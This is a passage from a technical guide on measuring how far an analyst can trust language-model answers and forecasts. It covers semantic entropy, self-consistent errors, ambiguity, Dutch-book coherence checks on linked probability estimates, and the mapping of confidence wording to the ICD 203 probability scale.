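Farquhar and colleagues handled this by checking one claim at a time. A language model lists the factual claims in the text and, for each one, writes questions that the claim would answer but that don't give it away. If the report states that the ship loaded twelve crates at Karachi, suitable questions include "How many crates did the ship load at Karachi?" and "Where did the ship load the twelve crates?" A yes-or-no question such as "Did the ship load twelve crates at Karachi?" would reveal the answer. The original model answers each question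 several times, and the tester calculates the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. The claim's score is the average entropy across its questions.

A test of this method used biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. Checking each claim took 18 new answers, three to each of six questions. The method separated true from false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

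Most of the method's mistakes came from poorly chosen questions, some of which missed the obvious point of the claim. Averaging can then hide a problem. If one question produces four different answers (1.39 nats) and the answers to each of the other five all agree, the claim's score averages only 0.23. For a report that could lead to a boarding, someone should write the questions about the cargo by hand and look at each result separately.

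### How much ten agreeing runs prove

A model that gives ten identical answers, and so has a measured entropy of zero, may still sometimes give a different one. If it does so with probability q in each run, the chance that ten independent runs all give the usual answer is (1 − q)¹⁰. That chance is about 5% when q is 26%, so after ten identical answers, the 95% upper limit on q is about 26%.

For n agreeing runs, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which for more than about twenty runs is close to 3/n.

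| Runs, all agreeing | Chance of a different answer could still be |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A split result is just as imprecise. If seven of ten runs name a centrifuge part, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true rate of giving that answer is about 35% to 93%.

All these figures describe how the model behaves with this prompt at this temperature. They don't give the probability that item 14 is a centrifuge part.

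Much research has tried to reduce the number of runs needed. In its post, OATML recommends about five runs and estimates that the whole process, including comparing meanings, takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating a single answer. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) matched the original method's AUROC with 59% as many runs. Their method uses other questions to estimate roughly how many meanings a question's answers will have, then updates the estimate after each run. It also uses the probability of each answer and does more runs for questions where the entropy is still unclear.

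The method's advantage over simple counting was greatest with very few runs. With two runs per question, its AUROC for Llama 3.2 on TriviaQA was 0.77, against 0.70 for counting. With five runs, the figures were 0.79 and 0.78.

This saving matters to a company that checks millions of answers. An analyst with one important question can usually pay for 59 runs, and should choose the number in advance. Someone who keeps adding runs until the answers look settled will tend to stop when several happen to agree by chance.

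### Meanings that never turned up

Ten runs usually miss some of the answers a model could give. Discrete semantic entropy gives those answers zero probability, so on average it is too low. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that this can happen even with only a few possible meanings. With as few as five meanings, where the second most common is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely as the first, and so on, ten runs will miss one on average.

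Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a small sample of animals. One remedy is to count the species seen exactly once. If there are many, there are probably others that haven't been seen at all. The Good–Turing formula estimates the share of the whole population that belongs to the observed species as 1 − f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of species seen once and n is the number of animals in the sample.

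In item 14's example, only the air compressor appeared once, so the estimated share is 1 − 1/10 = 90%. The Chao–Shen estimator multiplies each group's share by this figure, giving 0.63, 0.18 and 0.09. It then increases each group's contribution to the entropy to allow for similar groups that the sample probably missed. The entropy estimate rises from 0.80 to about 1.00 nats.

McCabe and colleagues developed a variant of this correction and tested it on five small models, judging it against an estimate from 100 runs. On BioASQ, where a question can have up to 15 reference answers, ten runs of Llama 3.1 8B gave a mean squared error of 1.68 with simple counting and 0.80 with their correction. They also found that estimating the number of possible meanings detected wrong answers about as well as most of the more complicated measures.

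McCabe and Huang (2026) note in *SENECA* that no method of estimating entropy is unbiased in general, and that estimates from the least biased methods often vary most from sample to sample. Their own method had the lowest average error in simulations with ten observations and more than ten categories.

The corrections also don't help when all ten runs agree, which is the result readers are most tempted to trust. No meaning has appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing share is zero and the corrected entropy stays at zero. The 26% limit is more informative in that case.

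Underestimating entropy matters less when the tester only wants to know which of several answers is least reliable, because the bias affects all of them. But every question needs the same number of runs, because scores from samples of different sizes aren't comparable. Five completely different answers give an entropy of 1.61 nats, while twenty give 3.00.

### Errors that come back every time

Repetition can't expose self-consistent errors, such as when a model misreads an ambiguous trade name the same way in every run. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such errors are. When a model answered a question wrongly at a temperature of zero, they asked the question 15 more times at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning.

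In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models on trivia and science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but the number of self-consistent errors (the same wrong answer on every run) stayed about the same or rose slightly. The models had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

This makes repetition less useful for finding errors as models improve. Suppose a small model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong and repeats 30 of those errors in every run, while a larger model gets 55 wrong and also repeats 30. Repetition misses 30% of the small model's errors but more than half of the larger model's. All nine models are older than those in use in late 2026, so current rates may differ.

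Tan and colleagues then measured how well several methods separated right answers from each kind of error. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA:

| Method | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.93 | 0.79 |

The fall in semantic entropy's score from 0.92 to 0.52 was almost inevitable, because semantic entropy measures variation between answers and the researchers had selected errors where the answers didn't vary. For a Mistral model on science questions, the AUROC was only 0.36, so right answers tended to vary more than the self-consistent errors did. The other two rows are more informative because those methods don't depend on variation between runs, yet both were still much worse at detecting these errors.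 The classifier did best, but training it requires questions with known answers, and it needs access to the model's internals, which most providers don't offer.

A set of questions with known answers can show how often a model's unanimous answers are false. Suppose the analyst runs 60 old manifest questions ten times each. All ten answers agree on 40 of the questions, and 4 of those 40 unanimous answers are false. The estimated error rate for unanimous answers is then 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 24%. That range is a much better guide to whether to trust a unanimous answer on the new manifest than the zero entropy is. Self-consistent errors also tend to differ between models, which is a reason to compare several.

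### Neighbouring questions

A model that gives the same correct answer every time can still change it when the prompt contains something misleading. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters answered correctly in all 30 runs. When they added an invented discussion before each question, in which several other AI agents gave the same plausible wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

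In one example, the model had to name the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. On its own, it always gave the right answer, Marcelo Viana. After the invented agents agreed on another Brazilian mathematician, Jacob Palis, the model switched to Palis.

The 33.8% figure is probably close to a worst case. In a later experiment with the same model and a different selection of questions, agents who unanimously gave a wrong answer reduced the model's accuracy to between 62% and 81%, and a single agent who gave the right answer made the model noticeably more accurate. A model can reasonably change its answer when others disagree, since their agreement with one another can be evidence. But intelligence files often contain reports that repeat one another's mistakes or that an adversary has planted, and thirty runs on a clean prompt don't show how the model will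 handle such a file.

Xu and colleagues looked for a way to predict which answers would survive. Their idea was that a fact is more secure if the model also gets related facts right. For each of 2,000 questions, they wrote about eight neighbouring questions on average. Some asked about attributes of the right answer (where Viana worked, for example), some about what must be true if the answer is right, and some asked the model to pick out the right person from similar ones. They called the resulting score neighbour-consistency belief:

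S = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p₀ is the share of runs in which the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for the m neighbouring questions. The bracketed part with its exponent is the geometric mean of the neighbours' shares. If the model always gets the main question right, and gets four neighbours right in 90%, 80%, 100% and 40% of runs, the score is 1 × (0.288)^(1/4) ≈ 0.73. If there is even one neighbour that the model never gets right, this formula gives a score of zero.

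They compared the top and bottom 35% of questions by this score, using only questions the model had answered correctly every time. Under pressure from other agents, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6% on the high-scoring questions and 28.8% on the low-scoring ones. For a version of Qwen3 that reasons before it answers, the drops were 11.3% and 22.6%. The other two models showed similar gaps.

The score predicts something that plain repetition misses, but it isn't certain why. High-scoring questions also tended to be about better-known and easier subjects. The neighbouring questions may partly measure how familiar a subject is, in which case a simple rating of its obscurity might predict some of the same things.

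The main obstacle for an analyst is that calculating the published score requires the right answer to the main question and to every neighbour. Xu and colleagues also used the right answer to write the neighbours. If nobody knows what item 14 is, the analyst can't calculate p₀ or write the neighbours this way.

An analyst could still borrow part of the method. Some neighbouring questions have answers that people can look up, such as which firms use the trade name, or how much a centrifuge rotor of that type weighs. If the model calls item 14 a rotor but gets these facts wrong, its identification deserves less trust. The analyst could also ask in separate conversations what item 14 weighs and what it is for, and see whether the answers fit a rotor. The results from Xu and colleagues don't establish how well either version works, so both would need testing on questions with known answers.

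### Missing knowledge or several right answers

A model's answers can also vary because the question has more than one right answer. Researchers call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and aleatoric when it comes from the question or the evidence. Semantic entropy combines the two. When asked "What is the ship carrying?", a model may answer "pumps" in one run and "pipes" in another because it is guessing, or because the ship is carrying both.

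An ambiguous question can have more than one right answer. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) give the example of asking for the most common type of rock in the Earth's crust, which is granite on the continents and mafic rock on the ocean floor. They tested six measures of uncertainty, including semantic entropy, on five models. High entropy went with a high error rate on clear questions, but on ambiguous ones the error rate was about the same whether entropy was high or low. They also cite Tomov and colleagues (2025), who found that measures based on consistency fell almost to the level of guessing on ambiguous questions.

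The amount of scatter in a model's answers is very little help in identifying its cause. For Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.54 for telling ambiguous questions from clear ones in AmbigQA, a set of questions that people have labelled for ambiguity. A classifier using the model's internal activity reached 0.73.

Clarifying the question and asking it again can help separate the causes of a model's uncertainty. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) found that clarification reduced uncertainty most for questions classed as ambiguous and least for those classed as showing a gap in the model's knowledge. But in one set of runs with a Llama 3 model, uncertainty fell by about a fifth even for the knowledge gaps. A modest fall after clarification is therefore weak evidence that ambiguity was the cause.

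The tester can also check whether a question is ambiguous before looking at the answers. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes generating several possible clarifications of the question and measuring how much they differ. Answers alone are an unreliable sign of ambiguity, because a model may give different answers to a clear question when it lacks the relevant knowledge, or repeat one answer to an ambiguous question when it always interprets the question the same way. The method detected ambiguity with an average AUROC of 0.63, which was an improvement but is still too low to replace a human reader.

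Rewording a question can also remove the ambiguity that the tester wanted to measure. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) warns that a generated paraphrase may settle on one interpretation. If "Where was the ship in early March?" becomes "In which port was the ship on 3 March?", the answers may all agree, but they no longer answer the original question. It's safer to look for ambiguity before writing any variants.

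Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues (2024) took a different approach, which Staliūnaitė and colleagues describe and test. It involves asking a question repeatedly while including earlier answers in the prompt. If the question simply has several right answers, seeing one of them shouldn't change how likely the model is to give each answer next. If the model lacks knowledge, an earlier answer may sway it. The measure is the mutual information between successive answers:

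I = Σ p(a, b) ln [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

where p(a, b) is the chance that the first answer is a and the second is b, and p(a) and p(b) are the separate chances of each. Suppose a model answers "granite" half the time and "mafic rock" half the time. If the first answer has no influence on the second, each of the four possible pairs has a probability of 25%, every logarithm is ln 1, and I is zero. If the model always copies the first answer, only two pairs are possible, each with a probability of 50%, and I is ln 2, or about 0.69. The semantic entropy of a single answer is 0.69 in both cases, so it can't separate them.

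This measure is weak because it assumes that only missing knowledge makes a model sensitive to earlier answers. A model that tends to copy whatever is in its prompt will get a high score even when both answers are right. In tests by Staliūnaitė and colleagues, the measure was also no better than semantic entropy at excluding the effect of ambiguity. Both had an AUROC of 0.54 for identifying ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, whereas a measure unaffected by ambiguity should score about 0.5.

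For a single important question, the most dependable approach is still to have people remove the ambiguity by hand. Two colleagues can list every reasonable reading of "What is the ship carrying?", such as the whole cargo, the main cargo by weight, or the contents of item 14. The tester then asks a separate question for each reading, or asks for a complete list where several answers can be true at once. If the model now answers each question consistently, the original wording probably caused the variation. If the answers about item 14 still vary between a centrifuge part and a pump, the model may lack the knowledge to identify it, or the documents may conflict.

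Rewording the question will not help if the model's answers vary because the documents conflict, as when a manifest lists a pump but an intercept mentions a rotor. To check for this, the tester can remove one document at a time and repeat the runs. If the model consistently answers "pump" without the intercept and "rotor" without the manifest, the conflicting documents are causing the disagreement, and the analyst has to decide which source to believe.

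## Checking linked probability estimates for contradictions

A forecast is hard to judge on its own, but forecasts of related events must be consistent with each other. Suppose an analyst asks a model how likely a strait is to close to shipping by the end of March, and it gives 45%. In a new conversation, the analyst asks about the end of June, and it gives 35%. Any closure by March is also a closure by June, so the second probability can't be lower than the first, and at least one of the estimates is wrong.

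Repetition alone would miss this mistake if the model gave the same two numbers in every run.

### The rules and the questions

Probabilities must obey a few rules whatever the events are. In the table, A is the event that the strait closes by the end of March, and P(A) is its probability.

| Rule | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(not A) = 1 − P(A) | If closure is 45%, staying open is 55% |
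| Implication | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | If closure by March is 45%, closure by June is at least 45% |
| Conjunction | P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | If closure is 45% and mine-laying 60%, both together are between 5% and 45% |
| Conditional | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | If closure is 45%, and mine-laying is 80% given a closure, both together are 36% |
| Total probability | P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B) | If talks have a 50% chance of failing, and closure is 70% if they fail and 20% if they don't, closure is 45% |

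To turn one estimate into linked questions, the analyst first defines the event precisely, for example as "commercial traffic through the strait stops for at least 72 hours". The analyst then varies one thing at a time. They can change the date, ask how likely it is that traffic continues without such a stoppage, or add an event such as mine-laying. For the added event, they ask both how likely the stoppage is if mines are laid and how likely it is that mines are laid and traffic stops.

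It's easy to write two questions that only seem linked. A strait that closes in March may have reopened by 30 June, so "Will the strait be closed on 30 June?" isn't just a later version of the March question. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) gives a subtler example. Having at least half the world's people living in Asia in 2050 doesn't guarantee that Asia will have at least 3 billion residents, because nobody knows how many people there will be in 2050. As with paraphrases, a second person should try to imagine a future in which the rule fails.

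Each question goes into its own session, with the same documents and forecast date. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) also recommends giving the model one fixed role for all the questions, since it isn't clear that estimates made in different roles ought to agree. The model should answer with a number, because words such as "likely" don't correspond to a fixed probability.

Asking each question several times helps separate contradictions from noise. Suppose ten runs of the March question average 45%, ten runs of the June question average 35%, and each group has a standard deviation of 8 points. The standard error of the gap is then about 3.6 points, so a 10-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

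### From a contradiction to a guaranteed profit

One way to measure how serious a contradiction is is to calculate how much money a trader could make from it. Suppose the model has to trade at its own probabilities. A contract that pays $1 if the strait closes by March costs $0.45, and one that pays $1 if it closes by June costs $0.35. The trader sells the model the March contract and buys the June contract from it.

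| What happens | March contract (sold) | June contract (bought) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strait closes by the end of March | 0.45 − 1 | 1 − 0.35 | +0.10 |
| It first closes between April and June | 0.45 | 1 − 0.35 | +1.10 |
| It doesn't close by the end of June | 0.45 | −0.35 | +0.10 |

The trader gains at least $0.10 in every case. Trading on inconsistent prices this way is called arbitrage, and a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens is called a Dutch book. These tests use the profit only to measure how badly the estimates conflict, and no money changes hands.

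If the model never changed its prices, the trader could repeat the deal forever for unlimited profit. Paleka and colleagues avoid this by imagining a market whose prices move as people trade. A trader who moves a price from f to p receives ln p − ln f if the event happens and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. A negative amount is a loss.

For n linked questions with the model's probabilities f₁, …, fₙ, the arbitrage measure is

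V = max over p₁, …, pₙ of [ min over possible outcomes of Σ gainᵢ ]

where gainᵢ is the trader's gain or loss on question i. The trader picks the new prices that make the worst possible outcome as profitable as it can be. The possible outcomes include only those that logic allows, so a closure by March without a closure by June is not among them. A conditional question whose condition never comes about contributes nothing. V is zero when the probabilities are consistent, and it grows as they conflict more.

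For the strait, the trader does best by moving both prices to about 0.40, which guarantees a profit of about 0.0105. Paleka and colleagues count a set of answers as a failure if V is 0.01 or more, so this set barely fails. They chose that threshold to correspond to giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%.

Because V uses logarithms, the same size of error gives a larger V near 0% and 100%. If a model gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance, the total is 10 points too high and V is about 0.01. If it gives them 89% and 1%, the total is 10 points too low, but V is about 0.057. That seems right, because calling the opposite almost impossible when the first answer implies it has an 11% chance is a bigger mistake than being 10 points out in the middle of the scale.

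### Do consistent forecasters make better forecasts?

Paleka and colleagues tested whether contradictions predict accuracy. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. All the questions were settled between May and August 2024, after the tested models' training data ended. GPT-4o combined the questions into linked sets, and another model call rejected sets that lacked the intended logical relationship. They also filtered out pointless combinations, such as SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice harvest.

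They used ten rules, including those in the table above, and asked the model each question separately. They tested eight models from 2024 as forecasters, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and o1-preview, and ran most of the eight both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 45% forecast that the strait will close scores 0.55² ≈ 0.30 if it closes and 0.45² ≈ 0.20 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

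The table shows how strongly forecasters' average arbitrage profits correlated with their Brier scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that more contradictions always went with proportionally worse forecasts, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Rule | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
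| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| "Either A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Conditional questions were the best guide to accuracy. Negation, probably the most obvious check, correlated with accuracy in the wrong direction on the news questions. The rule that the strait forecasts break did only moderately well. A second measure, which compares each conflict with the expected noise, tracked accuracy better overall (0.85 and 0.66).

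These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The 0.49 correlation comes from only 12 forecasters, several of them the same model with different instructions. Even if all 12 were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.8. The correlations may also partly reflect general ability, since better models tend to do better across tasks. The error rate on a general knowledge exam, which doesn't measure consistency, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, not far below the arbitrage measure's 0.62 and 0.49.

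The correlations also compare whole forecasters, so they may help an office choose between two models. They don't show that a particular forecast is more likely to be right because its linked set of estimates passed the check for contradictions.

Even OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason, often contradicted itself. It failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs, and the implication check on 27% of forecasting-site pairs and 18% of news pairs. The model is long out of date, but the same method works on any newer one. The researchers also published 3,000 sets of linked questions about events up to 2028, for which nobody can score the answers against real outcomes yet.

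### Dutch books against newer models

Checking one rule at a time can miss a conflict. Suppose a model gives each of three rival generals a 40% chance of becoming a country's next president. Any two of those numbers add up to 80%, which is fine, but all three add up to 120%.

A theorem by Bruno de Finetti makes it possible to test a whole set of probability estimates at once. A set is coherent if one assignment of probabilities to all the possible outcomes would produce every number in it. De Finetti proved that a set is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. Andrews points out that searching for the most profitable Dutch book therefore checks the answers against everything the laws of probability imply about them. If the search finds no Dutch book, no further test of the same numbers can find a contradiction.

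Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, ran this search on 15 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They kept the profit finite by limiting the trader's total stake to 1:

L = max over stakes with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1 of [ min over possible outcomes of Σ bᵢ(yᵢ − fᵢ) ]

Here bᵢ is the stake on event i (negative for a bet against it), and yᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the strait example, the trader stakes half a unit against March and half a unit on June, which guarantees a profit of 0.05. The result is also the size of the smallest adjustment that would make the set coherent, measured by the forecast that has to move furthest. Both forecasts have to move 5 points, to 40%.

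Each model received a stock's daily returns over the previous 60 trading days and estimated the chance that the next day's return would fall in one of four ranges, or in some combination of them. There were 100 cases with 14 questions each, and every question was asked in a separate session. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave 40.00% and 38.33% for two neighbouring ranges, which add up to 78.33%, but gave 81.67% for the two combined.

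Coherence separated the models much more clearly than accuracy did. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores only ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in profit and only 32 in Brier score. The two measures ranked the models very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although some models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would inflate their accuracy.

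Further experiments with GPT-OSS-120B show how much depends on the way the questions are asked:

- Asking all 14 questions in one prompt brought the profit down almost to zero. An analyst who wants to find contradictions should therefore keep the questions apart, since a model that sees them together can make the numbers add up without knowing any more about the stock.
- Irrelevant notes made the answers less coherent. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" had a significant effect, and one of the two largest came from a user's uninformed guess of 70%. Any stray remark should be the same in every session, or preferably absent.
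- Questions that linked two stocks or several days produced more contradictions than questions about one stock on one day. The strait questions, which link dates, mines and talks, are closer to the harder kind.

Randomness explained little of this. The model gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, so averaging helped only slightly.

GPT-5.1's estimates are noisier. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave it web search and asked it 1,587 forecasting questions published between May and July 2026, along with linked versions of each. The sum of its probabilities for an event and its opposite differed from 100% by about 22 percentage points on a root-mean-square average, which gives large misses extra weight. Averaging ten runs of every question roughly halved the violations of the implication rule, so noise caused a good part of them,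 but not all.

### Making the forecasts agree

Once an analyst finds a contradiction, it's tempting to fix the numbers. The smallest change that makes the strait forecasts consistent is to set both to 40%. This lowers the total squared error whatever happens:

| What happens | Total squared error before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The strait closes by the end of March | 0.725 | 0.720 |
| It first closes between April and June | 0.625 | 0.520 |
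| It doesn't close by the end of June | 0.325 | 0.320 |

The guarantee covers the two forecasts together, but the analyst may need only one of them. If the strait stays open, the original June forecast of 35% was better than the adjusted 40%. The calculation also doesn't show which of the original numbers deserved more trust.

Paleka and colleagues tried this kind of repair on GPT-4o mini, using their arbitrage measure to adjust each forecast against linked ones. Four rounds of adjusting forecasts against their negations cut the average negation violation from 0.036 to 0.004, but the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201 and violations of the conditional rule more than doubled. Adjusting against paraphrases improved the Brier score to 0.175, and adjusting against the total probability rule improved it to 0.173. The researchers concluded that making forecasts consistent with one rule did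 not reliably improve accuracy or consistency with other rules.

Yuan and colleagues compared several repairs on the GPT-5.1 forecasts:

| Repair | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Smallest adjustment that satisfies every rule | −2.8% |
| GPT-5.1 sees all the linked forecasts and reconciles them | +4.0% |
| Average of ten runs of the same question | −6.6% |
| A trained model reads the linked forecasts and the reasoning behind them | −9.3% |

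When asked to reconcile its own probability estimates, GPT-5.1 removed every contradiction, but its forecasts got worse. It saw the questions and the probabilities but not its earlier reasoning. The trained model also saw the reasoning, and its improvement shrank to 2.7% without that reasoning.

Two further experiments count against reading the last result as evidence that consistency itself makes forecasts better. Without a reward for consistency in training, the Brier score still improved by 9.7%, about as much as before. With repeated runs of a single question in place of the linked questions, it improved by 8.9%. Most of the gain seems to have come from using real outcomes to train a model to weigh up reasoning. Consistency was an added benefit, with little or no loss of accuracy.

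Training on outcomes doesn't necessarily make a model's estimates consistent either. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen3 model on about 52,000 forecasting questions drawn from the news. Its arbitrage violations fell by 15% overall, but negation violations rose by 46%.

An analyst with one contradictory pair can't train a model, but can read the reasoning behind both answers. For example, the March forecast may have relied on a report of minelayers leaving port that the June forecast never mentioned. The analyst can then check the report and ask both questions again with it included. If the reasoning doesn't explain the contradiction, averaging ten runs is an easy precaution, and its accuracy was not significantly different from the trained model's. Any contradiction that remains should be reported to whoever uses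 the forecast, because "35% to 45%, with the estimates for the two dates in the wrong order" is more honest than 40% alone.

### Coherent and still wrong

A forecaster who knows nothing about the world can pass the negation check by answering 50% to every question, because 50% and 50% add up to 100%. Paleka and colleagues note that this forecaster also passes the paraphrase and total probability checks. In total, it passes seven of their ten rules, including implication and conjunction.

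Answering 50% to every question breaks the conditional rule, because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. It also breaks the three-event version of that rule, and the rule that the chance of "A or B" equals the chance of A plus the chance of "B but not A", since 50% plus 50% is 100%. On the news questions, these three rules had the highest correlations with accuracy under the arbitrage measure. That may be partly because a model can't pass them by keeping its estimates near 50%.

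For the strait, the analyst should therefore include at least one conditional question and one three-way split: the strait closes by March, it first closes between April and June, or it doesn't close by the end of June. Someone who answers 50% each time gives the three outcomes a total of 150%. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scores forecasters in a similar way, checking both chains of events in which one implies the next and sets of outcomes of which exactly one must happen.

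Even the full Dutch book search can't detect a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent but wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. All of that person's probabilities are 0% or 100%, and none of them contradict each other. More realistically, a model might mistake a routine naval exercise for preparations to block the strait. It might then give 70% for a closure by March, 85% for a closure by the end of June and 15% for no closure by then. The search would find no contradiction in these estimates, although they all rest on the same mistake.

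## Comparing stated confidence with the wording of the answer

A model may express its confidence in a finding in words such as "almost certain" and as a percentage. It may also put the finding more strongly in the summary than in the body of the report, or change its stated confidence when asked again. These expressions of confidence should be consistent, although they don't show whether the finding is true. If a report calls it almost certain that a ship is carrying centrifuge parts but gives this a 70% probability, an analyst can see that something is wrong without inspecting the cargo.

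### Words with agreed numbers

Comparing a word with a number requires knowing which numbers the word covers. In the 1964 CIA essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, the analyst Sherman Kent recalled estimating the chance of a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia. He thought analysts should first decide how likely the attack was and then find language that conveyed exactly that judgement.

US intelligence analysts now follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published as *Analytic Standards* (2015) and has since amended. To express a likelihood, they must use terms from one of two sets of seven. If they mix the sets, they must add a note explaining that the terms paired across the sets mean the same thing.

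British analysts use a similar scale, the probability yardstick, which appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| US terms | US range | Nearest British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
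| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

A 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one, so a tester has to tell the model which scale to use.

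### Very likely, with low confidence

ICD 203 distinguishes how likely an event is from how confident the analyst is in the basis for that judgement. Confidence depends on the logic and evidence behind the judgement, including the number and quality of sources. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse them. An analyst would therefore split "very likely, with low confidence" into two sentences: "The ship is very likely carrying centrifuge parts. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one informant."

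Suppose an analyst's informant has an 80% chance of being reliable. If the informant is reliable, the chance of centrifuge parts is 95%, and if not, it is 45%. The overall probability is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 45% = 85%, which is "very likely", but if the analyst learns that the informant is a fraud, the estimate drops to 45%. Another analyst might reach the same 85% from a dozen independent documents, none of which could move the figure by more than a few points. Both analysts should write "very likely", but only the second should claim high confidence.

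This works less well near the ends of the scale. NIU (2024), a discussion paper that the US National Intelligence University wrote in 2019, gives the example of analysts who judge, with low confidence, that a country will "almost certainly" invade its neighbour tomorrow. The paper calls this combination nonsensical, and arithmetic supports that view. Suppose again that losing the informant would cut the estimate to 45%. An estimate of 85% is consistent with up to a 27% chance that the informant is unreliable, but an estimate of 97% allows only about a 5% chance. An analyst who trusts the source that much has little reason to report low confidence.

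According to the same paper, ICD 203 never defined the confidence levels, so agencies applied different criteria, which confused senior readers. A tester should therefore define the levels in the prompt. One older US definition, reproduced in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021), ties high confidence to high-quality information from multiple sources. British analysts also consider how rigorous the analysis was and how quickly the situation is changing.

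Models seem to be much better at putting likelihood into words than certainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on lists of 100 simulated estimates of the same probability, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. Each model had to choose one of seven words for how likely the event was and one of seven phrases for how certain the prediction was. A score of 1 meant that the choices always followed the order of the underlying numbers and used the whole scale. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty, and no model exceeded 0.40 for certainty. The models mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", even when the researchers gave them the exact figures.

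The 0.37 figure depends partly on how the researchers measured certainty, and it rose to 0.57 with another measure. Even so, when a model writes "moderate confidence", the phrase may be a poor guide to the model's evidence. It's safer to ask the model to list the sources for each judgement and have a person assign the confidence level.

### A percentage beside a word

Suppose a model writes, "It is almost certain that item 14 is a centrifuge part (70%)." Under ICD 203, "almost certain" starts at 95% and 70% is "likely", so the wording and the number are at least 25 points apart. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) lists survey results with a similar gap, with median readings of 95% for "almost certain" and 70% for "likely".

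As with linked forecasts, asking for the word and the number in separate sessions is a stricter test, because a model that has just written "almost certain" can pick a number to match.

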